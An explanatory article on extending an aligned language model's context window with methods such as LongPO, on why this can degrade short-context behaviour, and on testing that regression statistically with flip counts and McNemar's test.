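# How to extend an aligned language model's context window without losing its short-context behaviour

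## Background on context windows, alignment training and KL divergence

A language model's *context window* is the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it can take as input at once. Developers usually do most of a model's training on texts of a few thousand or a few tens of thousands of tokens, and they teach it to follow instructions on inputs of about that size or smaller. Context extension is further training that enlarges the context window, for example to hundreds of thousands of tokens. This can make the model worse at tasks it already did well on short inputs.

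Suppose a company runs a chat model with a 32K window (K is roughly a thousand tokens) and trains it further to read 128K, so that customers can submit whole contracts and code bases. The company also wants ordinary short questions to get the same kind of answer as before, with the same facts right, the same format and the same requests declined. A model's *short-context behaviour* is everything it does on inputs within its original window, and a *regression* is any loss of that behaviour relative to the model before extension. The company could keep the old model for short inputs and use the new one only for long inputs, but it would then have to host two models and switch between them partway through any conversation that grew past 32K.

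*LongPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the context windows of two chat models of about seven billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both models reach 128K tokens, and the Mistral model later reaches 512K. The method, short-to-long preference optimization, combines three earlier techniques: a rescaled position encoding, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and a penalty built on KL divergence.

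### Tokens and window sizes

A token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. Anthropic equates 200K tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, the company's old window holds about 80 pages and its new one about 320.

The leading commercial models of late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1M for all four of its latest models, from Claude Fable 5.2 to the small Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) give 1,048,576 for Gemini 4 Argon. Some models have smaller windows. Grok 4.6 had 500K in August, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), and the open-weight Gemma 4 family goes up to 256K, according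 to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. The advertised window often has to hold both input and output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window made up of at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output.

128K is small by that standard, but it is still a common size in published research on context extension, which tends to use open models of seven or eight billion parameters that a small group can afford to train.

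People use long windows for books, code bases, case files and long conversations. According to Google's *Long context*, the small windows of earlier models led developers to quickly adopt retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step selects a few passages and passes only those to the model. This works well when the answer is in one place that the search can find, but badly when the search misses the passage or the answer depends on details scattered across the document.

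Training at full length from the start would avoid the extension step, but it takes a lot of computation. In the standard design, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a text four times as long needs about sixteen times as many comparisons. Long documents are also scarcer than short ones.

### How a model tells how far apart two tokens are

Attention is the part of the network that compares tokens. For each token, the network computes a *query* vector and a *key* vector. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with each earlier token's key to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation. A plain dot product does not depend on the order of the tokens, so the network must get position information from another source.

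Most current open models encode token positions with RoPE, short for rotary position embedding. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two rotated arrows depends on the angle between them, so position affects it only through the *difference* between the two tokens' positions. For example, the rotation between tokens 100 and 105 is the same as between tokens 10,000 and 10,005.

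The pairs turn at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. For vectors of $d$ numbers, pair $i$ (counting from zero) turns through $b^{-2i/d}$ radians per token, where $b$ is a constant called the *base*. The first pair turns one radian per token whatever the base is. With 64 pairs and a base of 10,000, the last pair turns about 0.000115 radians per token. Fast pairs distinguish nearby tokens, and slow pairs carry information about long distances.

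Long inputs cause trouble for the slow pairs. In a model with these settings and a training length of 8,192 tokens, the slowest pair turns at most about 54 degrees during training. Between two tokens 32,768 positions apart, it turns about 217 degrees, an angle the network's weights were never trained to handle. The fast pairs don't have this problem because they turn full circle many times within the first few hundred tokens. *LongReD* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of why extended models get worse on short texts, describes positions past the window as out-of-distribution and reports that performance drops significantly there.

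Extension therefore usually begins with a change to the angles, and there are two common ways to make it:

- *Interpolation* divides every position number by a constant. Divide by four, and position 32,768 gets the angles that used to belong to 8,192. The price is that neighbouring tokens now stand only a quarter as far apart in angle.
- *Raising the base* slows the slow pairs a great deal and the fast pairs hardly at all. In the example above, a base of about 41,000 would bring the slowest pair back to 54 degrees at a distance of 32,768 tokens. The somewhat faster pairs next to it need a larger increase.

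In practice researchers go much further than 41,000. Dong and colleagues raised the base of Llama-3-8B, a model with a window of 8,192, to 20 million for a 32K window and to 100 million for 128K. Chen and colleagues used 10 million. (Both papers write the base as θ, and Chen and colleagues use the same letter for the weights of the model in training. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

Either change also alters the angles inside short inputs, which is one reason short-context behaviour can shift. Further training on long documents then adapts the network to the new angles.

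### From text prediction to a chat model

A chat model is trained in several stages. The first is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The pretrained model has learned a lot of information but does not converse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the correct answer, George W. Bush, but then adds unwanted text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the position of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar.

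*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) comes next. The model is given questions with example answers and learns to reproduce the answers. Lambert describes this stage as teaching format and the basis of instruction-following. *Preference training* follows, using data on which of two answers people prefer. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

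A model trained on demonstrations and preferences in this way is called *aligned*. It follows instructions and behaves more or less as its developers intend. Nearly all of this training uses short examples. People find it hard to compare two answers about a 300-page document, and Chen and colleagues report that the developers of the Llama 3.1 models used only about 0.1% long-context data for alignment. So when the company with the 32K chat model trains it on long documents, it is changing a model whose aligned behaviour comes almost entirely from short examples.

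### KL divergence

To keep a model close to what it was, one needs a measure of closeness. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

For each outcome $y$, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the probability of $y$ under $p$. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

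Suppose one model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, while another is evenly split. Then $p=(0.9,\,0.1)$ and $q=(0.5,\,0.5)$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$$

So the order matters. The two distributions differ most on "no", to which $q$ gives five times the probability that $p$ does. "No" counts for only a tenth of the average when $p$ comes first, but half when $q$ does. In general, the divergence is large when the first distribution often produces outputs that are very unlikely under the second. It is much less sensitive to outputs that the second distribution produces and the first does not.

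A language model has too many possible answers to list, but we can estimate the KL divergence between two models by sampling answers from the first. Both models generate an answer one token at a time, each from a distribution over the vocabulary. The divergence over whole answers is the sum of the divergences between these distributions at each step, averaged over the first model's answers.

### The two standard objectives

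Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the first widely used form of preference training for language models. It starts by training a separate *reward model* on human rankings, so that it gives an answer a score. The language model then trains towards the following objective, here in the form that Chen and colleagues give:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

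Here $x$ is a prompt from the data set $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ is an answer. The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, typically of the same model before this stage began. The reward model $r_\phi$ scores the answer, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, so without the second term the policy could drift towards strange outputs that happen to score well.

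Because the policy comes first in this divergence, the term penalises new behaviour more heavily than lost behaviour, though customers may notice the loss just as much. Suppose the reference model answers a vague request with a clarifying question half the time and with a direct answer the other half. A policy that drops the clarifying question has a divergence of only $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. A policy that one time in ten produces something the reference would produce one time in a million has a divergence of about 1.06 nats. The term also covers only the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so if those are all long documents, it does not directly limit changes in the replies to short questions.

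Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a reward model or a sampling loop. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective has a known form: it multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the total is one. Turn that equation around, and the reward becomes an expression in the two models' probabilities:

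$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute. But preference data only ever compare two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains depends only on how far the log-probability of each answer has shifted from the reference:

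$$h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss compares the shifts of the two answers and averages over the preference data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser). The shift $h$ is the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become since training began, and $\beta$ scales the difference between the two shifts. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both shifts are zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.626.

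The loss is still 0.626 if the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, because it depends only on the gap between the two changes. DPO is derived from the RLHF objective, which includes a KL term, but the DPO loss does not compute that term, and a DPO run can lower the probability of both answers while raising that of some other kind of answer. LongPO keeps the form of this loss but changes the text the reference model conditions on.

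RLHF and DPO also differ in where their answers come from. RLHF samples each answer from the current policy, scores it and updates the weights, which makes it *on-policy* training. DPO in its standard form uses a fixed data set of answer pairs, often written by other models or by people, which makes it *off-policy*. Even the model's own answers become off-policy once its weights change. If a company collects answers from its chat model on Monday and trains on them all week, by Friday it is training on the answers of an older version of the model. Sampling fresh answers avoids this, but at 128K tokens it takes a lot of compute, because after every update the model has to process the whole document again before it can write a new answer.

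## Why training on long inputs changes behaviour on short ones

Context extension changes the angles that encode positions, then trains the weights on long documents. Both changes affect how the model responds to short questions.

The losses can be large and vary by task. When Dong and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B's context window from 8K to 32K tokens by training on a billion tokens of long text, its average over five groups of short benchmarks fell from 55.2 to 51.0. Its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell only from 64.8 to 62.0, but its score on HumanEval, which tests writing short Python functions, fell from 34.8 to 14.0. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports a drop in mathematics too, from 77.1 to 62.8 on school word problems after a long-document stage.

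There are at least four candidate causes, and most experiments mix several of them.

### New angles on short text

Raising the base changes the model's computation on short text before any training. Llama-3-8B has a base of 500,000 and 64 pairs in each attention *head* (one of many copies of the attention computation that run side by side). Pair 20, counting from zero, turns about 47 degrees between two tokens fifty positions apart, a distance of a sentence or two. It turns only about 9 degrees with the base of 100 million that Dong and colleagues chose for a 128K window.

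To measure the effect, Dong and colleagues compared the original and extended models on the same text. *Hidden-state similarity* compares the vectors that the two models compute for each token at a given layer. It is the average cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{Sim}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{v_t\cdot\hat v_t}{\|v_t\|\,\|\hat v_t\|}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $v_t$ is the original model's vector for token $t$, and $\hat v_t$ is the extended model's. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. *Attention KL* applies the KL divergence to the attention weights of a single head:

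$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le t}a_{t,j}\log\frac{a_{t,j}}{\hat a_{t,j}}$$

where $a_{t,j}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$ in the original model, and $\hat a_{t,j}$ is the same weight in the extended one.

The test texts were 1,000 samples of 8,192 tokens, the full length of the old window. In the table below, "before" means that the base has changed but the weights have not. Dong and colleagues trained the first two models on a billion tokens each. The company Gradient AI made the third from the chat version of Llama 3.

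| Extended model | New base | Similarity before | Similarity after | Attention KL before (×10⁻⁵) | Attention KL after (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 32K | 20 million | 0.92 | 0.95 | 3.51 | 1.51 |
| Llama-3-8B, 128K | 100 million | 0.83 | 0.94 | 6.74 | 1.68 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 262K | 280 million | 0.76 | 0.91 | 8.75 | 2.50 |

For the 128K model, the new base alone lowered similarity to 0.83, and training raised it back to 0.94. Training reversed most of the shift, but a cosine of 0.94 still corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees. Dong and colleagues call the remaining shift *distribution drift*. The new encoding may not account for all of it, since any further training moves hidden states somewhat, even if the encoding stays the same.

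The drift seems to affect the model's answers. For 15 extended models, Dong and colleagues list the similarity to the original and the share of the original MMLU score that the model kept, and the correlation between the two is about 0.95. That correlation could arise because aggressive extension does several kinds of damage at once and similarity just tracks how aggressive it was. Eight of the 15 models allow a cleaner comparison, because they had the same training length (32K) and the same amount of training (256 million tokens) and differed only in the position encoding. Among these, the rescaling itself lowered MMLU scores, and more rescaling lowered them further. The model with a base of 5 million kept 96.0% of its score, the one with 50 billion kept 92.3%, and the one with $5\times10^{20}$ kept 87.2%. Interpolation by a factor of 4 kept 94.0%, and by a factor of 16 kept 86.6%.

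The paper's theoretical argument is weaker. Dong and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much attention scores differ between two bases, and conclude that larger bases cause larger changes because the bound grows with the base. But a larger upper bound doesn't imply a larger change, and this one stays well above zero even when the two bases are identical.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible mechanism. Some heads pick out tokens by position, such as the previous token, and rely mostly on the fast pairs. Others pick out tokens by content and rely mostly on the slow pairs. Most rescaling methods slow the slow pairs far more than the fast ones, so they barely affect the positional heads but shift the content-matching ones, especially for distant tokens. Gelberg and colleagues observed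 both effects in Qwen2.5-0.5B with an extension factor of only 2. They used this mechanism to explain failures on long texts, and the same reasoning suggests that the effect on short texts should be smaller.

Performance on short tasks can drop very little when the extension is modest and the rotation angles are chosen carefully. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024) reports an average loss of 0.12 points on short tasks when its own method doubles LLaMA2-7B's window to 8K. At 16K, the loss was up to 0.53 points with YaRN, which interpolates the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions and leaves the fast ones unchanged, and larger with plain interpolation.

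Another remedy is to keep the old angles for short inputs. *LongRoPE2* (Shang et al., 2025) trains one set of weights to use the original encoding on short sequences and a rescaled one on long sequences. It extended Llama-3-8B to a 128K context with 10 billion training tokens and kept over 98.5% of the model's short-context performance. This result doesn't show how much of the usual loss comes from the encoding, because training on short sequences also counteracts forgetting.

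### Forgetting

A neural network that trains on new data tends to get worse at what it learned from the old data, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. To look for it, Dong and colleagues saved copies of Llama-3-8B at intervals during training at a 32K context length and tested each copy on MMLU, HumanEval, PIQA (common sense about physical objects) and TriviaQA. Scores recovered at first, usually within 32 training steps, and then gradually declined. At 64 sequences per step, 32 steps is about 65 million tokens, a sixteenth of a billion-token run.

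We would expect the early recovery if the weights were adapting to the new angles. The later decline is harder to explain this way, because the angles stay fixed throughout. I think this is the best evidence for two separate causes. Stopping at step 32 to avoid the decline would leave the model with very little training on long documents.

The standard remedy for forgetting is *replay*, mixing data like that used in earlier training into the new training. Dong and colleagues replaced half of the long text with 8K-token texts and kept the total at a billion tokens. PIQA rose from 74.1 to 78.2, slightly above the original model's 78.0. TriviaQA rose from 70.7 to 72.8, recovering a little under half of its loss. MMLU gained only half a point, and HumanEval rose from 14.0 to 16.5, still less than half of the original 34.8.

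Replay went wrong in a related run in the same paper, in which Dong and colleagues mixed the long text with a broader set of short texts, including some instruction data. Scores on two reading tests, SQuAD v2 and DROP, fell from 72 and 53 in the original model to below 1. The score on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no answers, stayed at 82.6. The drop would be a problem for customers whatever its cause, but it looks more like a broken answer format than a loss of reading ability.

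It is also unclear how much of the forgetting is due to length. The long documents came from SlimPajama, a public corpus that differs from Meta's own training data for Llama 3, so short SlimPajama texts might cause some decline as well. Training on those short texts with the old base would show how much. The proportion of long text does seem to matter. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes trial extensions of 10 billion tokens. Scores on short tasks fell by 2.5 points with a mixture containing 66% long text, and by 0.8 points with one containing 34%.

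There is some evidence that forgetting is avoidable. Dong and colleagues note that two earlier projects trained on more than 100 billion tokens and found some short-text abilities largely unaffected or even improved. If forgetting built up with every step, those models should have done far worse on short text than one trained on a billion tokens. Perhaps a run that large, with enough varied text, is more like ordinary pretraining than a narrow adaptation. Whatever the explanation, this approach takes a hundred times as many tokens as Dong and colleagues used.

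The form of the training data may matter more than its length. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) describes a model for images and text whose context was extended by training on questions and answers about long documents. Although this data included no short examples, the model's average short-context score fell only from 66.47 to 65.48. The suggested explanation is that questions and answers still give the model practice at following instructions, however long the document is.

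*When Long Helps Short* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers tuned five copies of a Llama-3-8B model that already had a 512K window, each on a billion tokens from a different instruction set. Two of the sets were short and three were long. On nine short benchmarks, the copies tuned on long data averaged between 57.8 and 58.3, and those tuned on short data averaged 53.4 and 57.5. Most of the apparent advantage comes from one weak short set. The paper also doesn't compare the copies with the model before tuning, so all five could have regressed somewhat. Still, if long examples were harmful in themselves, we would expect all three long-data copies to score below the better short-data copy, and they scored slightly above it.

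### A reference model that is poor at long inputs

Preference training on long inputs has a further problem. RLHF and DPO both safeguard existing behaviour by keeping the policy close to a reference model, which works well when the reference is already good at the task. But a model with a 32K window reads 128K tokens poorly, so keeping the policy close to it on such inputs preserves bad answers and doesn't carry over the model's good behaviour on short inputs. LongPO was designed to address this problem. Unlike new angles or long documents, the constraint does no damage of its own.

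### Reading from context instead of storing in weights

A model can name the capital of Mongolia because its weights encode the fact or because the prompt contains it. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* that training with long, informative context leads a model to store less in its weights and depend more on the prompt. Suppose a model is learning to predict a character's profession on page 200 of a novel, and page 10 states it. The model can look the profession up if page 10 is in the context window, but otherwise it has to rely on its weights.

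They also state the idea formally. Let $\tau$ be the task, $W$ the weights, and $I(W;\tau)$ the mutual information between them, which measures how much the weights reveal about the task. Let $\mathcal{R}_k$ be the expected loss of a predictor that has $k$ tokens of context. Then

$$\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)=\inf\, I(W;\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{R}_k\le\rho$$

is the least task information that the weights must hold to get the loss down to $\rho$. A predictor with more context can always ignore the extra part, so $\mathcal{I}_m(\rho)\le\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ whenever $m>k$. This shows that a model with a longer window *can* get by with less in its weights. It does not show that training will actually produce such a model, and for that we need experiments.

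In the main experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. They trained each size with seven context windows, from 512 to 32,768 tokens, keeping the text and the number of updates the same. Each model kept one window and one position encoding throughout training, with no extension, so neither a change of angles nor a switch from short to long data can explain the differences.

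Both tests used short inputs, averaging 65 tokens for the multiple-choice questions and 135 for SuperGLUE, a language-understanding suite. Accuracy on both rose as the training window grew to about 2,048 tokens, then fell with longer windows. The models predicted ordinary text best with a window of about 8,192 tokens. This pattern held at all four model sizes.

A control experiment at the two smallest sizes suggests that length alone is not responsible. Uzunoglu and colleagues filled the windows with shuffled 512-token pieces from different books, which kept the input just as long but made the distant text useless. Loss on ordinary text then stayed flat across all window sizes, with neither the initial gain nor the later decline.

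A second experiment directly varied how useful the context was. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology, with eight sentences of background before each question. All eight sentences supported the right answer for some copies of a model and came from an unrelated field for others. The table gives the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter model on new questions.

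| Background at test time | Before fine-tuning | Tuned with unrelated background | Tuned with supporting background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the right answer | 85.4% | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| None | 63.5% | 64.7% | 58.4% |
| Supports a wrong answer | 36.9% | 43.0% | 28.5% |

Fine-tuning with supporting background improved the model's answers when such background was available, but lowered its score on questions without it by about five points. All five model sizes did worse on questions without background after tuning with supporting background than with unrelated background, though at 8 billion parameters the gap was only 1.7 points and not statistically significant. The inputs stayed at a few hundred tokens, so the experiment varied how useful the context was but not how long it was. A company that trains on questions about long contracts would increase both.

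Uzunoglu and colleagues also found some evidence about the mechanism. When they updated only the attention weights of the three smaller Qwen3 models, accuracy with misleading background was 6 to 12 points lower than when they updated only the feed-forward layers, which other researchers associate with stored facts. With no background, the gap was only 2 to 3 points. The shift also varies by task. In toy tasks, small models came to depend on prompt examples for string and bit operations, but hardly at all for digit arithmetic or a simple cipher.

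Zheng and colleagues tested for the same kind of dependence by putting a false statement before a geography question. For example, they stated that Shijiazhuang is a new city in the USA, then asked whether it is in China. The model trained on short data answered correctly 99.8% of the time, and the model trained on long data 50%. They interpret this as overconfidence in the context, but I'm not sure that it is, because a model that always believed the false statement should score close to zero, and 50% is what guessing would give. The two data sets also differ in more than length, since the short one consists of ordinary chat and the long one trains models to answer from documents.

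For context extension, this fourth cause is plausible but less well established than the first two. An extended model stored its knowledge during pretraining, on far more text than the extension uses. Results from models trained from scratch don't show how much of that knowledge a billion tokens of long documents would displace.

### Which causes apply to an aligned model

Much of this evidence comes from base models, which have been pretrained but not aligned. These include the models used for the forgetting curve, the replay test, the *Olmo 3* trial runs and the Gutenberg experiments, as well as 12 of the 15 models in the MMLU comparison.

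The problem with position encodings should affect aligned models too, since alignment doesn't change how a model encodes positions. The results for the other three models in the MMLU comparison support this. Gradient AI extended all three from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Dong and colleagues found that the model with a 262K-token window kept 94.5% of the original MMLU score, the one with a window of about one million tokens kept 91.1%, and the one with about four million kept 85.6%.

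Microsoft's Phi-3 chat models come in 4K and 128K versions. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested both versions at two model sizes, and the 128K version did significantly worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. Microsoft made the long versions by rescaling the position encoding and then training them further, so the result confirms that aligned models regress but doesn't show how much each step contributed.

Forgetting is probably a bigger risk for an aligned model than the base-model experiments suggest. Long documents resemble a base model's original training data, but they contain few examples of an assistant answering a question, declining a request or asking what the user meant. Training on them therefore gives an aligned model little practice in these behaviours. Benchmarks of exam questions, code and trivia might not detect the loss, so a model could keep its MMLU score and still begin to answer requests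 that it used to decline.

The other two causes depend on the training data. The problem with the reference model arises only in preference training, so it does not affect a chat model extended with plain text alone. The shift towards reading from context is most likely when the training questions come with documents that contain the answers, as they usually do in preference data for long inputs.

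Developers can avoid some of these problems by extending the base model first and aligning it afterwards, or by repeating supervised fine-tuning after the extension. Zheng and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, starting from a Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had since trained on long documents. The resulting model can be a good chat model, but it won't necessarily behave as the original did. A company whose customers rely on the old answers would still have to check, question by question, which answers had changed.

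## Setting the tests for short-context regression before training

To see which answers have changed, the company needs a record of the old model's answers. It should make that record before training starts, because the serving software, the prompt template or the grading model may be different by the time the new model is ready. It should also set a *pass mark*, the largest drop in score it will accept, before it has any results, because a one-point drop is easy to excuse after an expensive training run.

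The baseline should include the old model's answer to every item, and the company should run the old model twice because some answers change even between identical runs. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 test questions with exactly the same command, and 1.3% of the items switched between right and wrong. Using different serving software or hardware raised the figure to 2.4–2.8%. These changes happen because 16-bit numbers are rounded, so adding the same terms in a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change one token and then everything after it.

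The company will probably test several saved copies of the model during training and keep the best. Choosing a copy by its test score inflates that score, so the final decision needs questions that were not used to choose the copy.

### What the usual tests measure

Chen and colleagues used the first five tests in this table to check short-context behaviour. The other three are common additions.

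| Test | Items | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | Exam questions in 57 subjects, four options | Most probable option |
| ARC-Challenge (ARC-C) | 1,172 | School science questions, usually four options | Most probable option |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | Pick the sensible continuation of a short passage from four | Most probable option |
| Winogrande | 1,267 | Decide which of two nouns fits a blank | Most probable option |
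| MT-Bench | 80 | Open requests, each with a follow-up | Another model grades the answers out of 10 |
| IFEval | 541 | Requests with explicit constraints, such as a word count | A program checks the constraints |
| MATH | 5,000 | Competition mathematics problems | A program compares the final answer |
| HumanEval | 164 | Short Python functions | A program runs the code |

In the four multiple-choice tests, the test software usually picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability, so the model doesn't write an answer. These tests cover a lot of knowledge with little compute, but they can't detect changes in tone, length or format, or whether the model has stopped asking users to clarify what they meant.

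Worked examples in the prompt can hide further changes. Chen and colleagues put 5 solved examples before each MMLU and Winogrande question, 10 before each HellaSwag question and 25 before each ARC-C question, which customers rarely do. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had gone through extra pretraining on code. When asked plain questions in a chat format, the models often surrounded the answer with code and seemed to have forgotten a great deal. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, because the examples showed the models how to answer. The company should test with examples to measure what the model still knows, and without them to get closer to what a customer would see.

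MT-Bench does make the model write, but it has only 80 prompts and its grades are noisy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed chat models by storing their weights at lower precision. One compressed version of Llama-2-13B-chat scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, against 6.52 for the original, and they attribute such gains to noise in the grading. A difference of 0.3 between an extended model and its original therefore means little. It would be more informative to have a grader compare the two models' answers, in random order, on a few hundred prompts from the company's own traffic.

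IFEval, MATH and HumanEval need no grading model, and a single mistake partway through an answer can make the whole item count as wrong. When Dong and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B, its HumanEval score fell much further than its MMLU score. Some of these tests are now easy for strong models, and *G²PTQ* (2026), a study of compression, uses GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) and IFBench (instruction-following).

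### Why multiple-choice scores can hold while open-ended answers change

A multiple-choice score changes only when a different option becomes the most probable. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.80 and the next one 0.10, training can reduce the 0.80 to 0.40 without changing the score. A written answer can change at any token. If the most probable token changes at 1% of positions and the model always chooses the most probable token, a 300-token answer has about a 95% chance of diverging somewhere ($1-0.99^{300}$). Many of these divergences affect only the wording, but some change the result.

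Dutta and colleagues compared models before and after compression, using six compression schemes and seven tests. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the original, yet up to 13.6% of items changed between right and wrong. They expected losses to outnumber gains, since only one of the three alternatives to a wrong answer is correct on a four-option question. But the models' wrong answers had a smaller lead in probability over the next option. In Llama-2-70B-chat, the gap between the best and second-best option on MMLU averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. After one form of 4-bit compression, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became correct, which kept total accuracy nearly level.

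The same compressed model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.43 to 7.02. It ignored an instruction to begin a story with a given sentence, and when asked to start every sentence with an A, it capitalised the second word of every sentence instead. The researchers picked these examples themselves and call their reading subjective, but multiple-choice tests can't detect errors of this kind.

Compression is closer to random noise than training is. Training on long documents pushes a model in a consistent direction, so there is less reason to expect gains and losses to cancel. They still can. Harmon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with s1.1-7B, a version fine-tuned on a small set of reasoning examples. After correcting for guessing, they found that 7.7% of items had gone from right to wrong and 9.1% from wrong to right. The balance differed by subject. In a category of sports and film questions,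 12.1% went from right to wrong and only 5.7% from wrong to right. They argue against using a single average as the summary, because knowing one US president doesn't compensate for forgetting another.

### Counting flips and testing the difference

A *flip* is a test item that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after, or the reverse. Let $b$ be the number of items that went from correct to incorrect, $c$ the number that went from incorrect to correct, and $N$ the total number of items. Accuracy falls by $(b-c)/N$.

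The flip counts in the following example are invented, but the accuracies are those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU, 74.28% before LongPO and 73.64% after. If each score is simply the share of the 14,042 questions answered correctly, the model gets about 90 fewer right after LongPO.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 9,868 | 562 |
| **Old model wrong** | 472 | 3,140 |

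Someone who had only the two averages might compare them as if each model had answered its own random sample of questions:

$$z=\frac{0.7428-0.7364}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.7428\times0.2572}{14{,}042}+\dfrac{0.7364\times0.2636}{14{,}042}}}\approx 1.2$$

Here $z$ is the difference divided by its standard error, and by the usual convention a value below about 2 could easily be chance. But both models answered the same questions, and most of the uncertainty in each score comes from which questions happen to be in the test. That part cancels when we compare the models item by item. The 13,008 items on which the models agree tell us nothing about which is better. If the new model is no worse, each remaining item is like the toss of a fair coin, as likely to be a loss as a gain. This is McNemar's test, published in 1947:

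$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{562-472}{\sqrt{562+472}}\approx 2.8$$

In the example, 4.00% of items flipped to wrong and 3.36% to right. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact one-sided version, which calculates the chance of at least 562 heads in 1,034 tosses of a fair coin. That chance is about 0.3%, so the loss is probably real.

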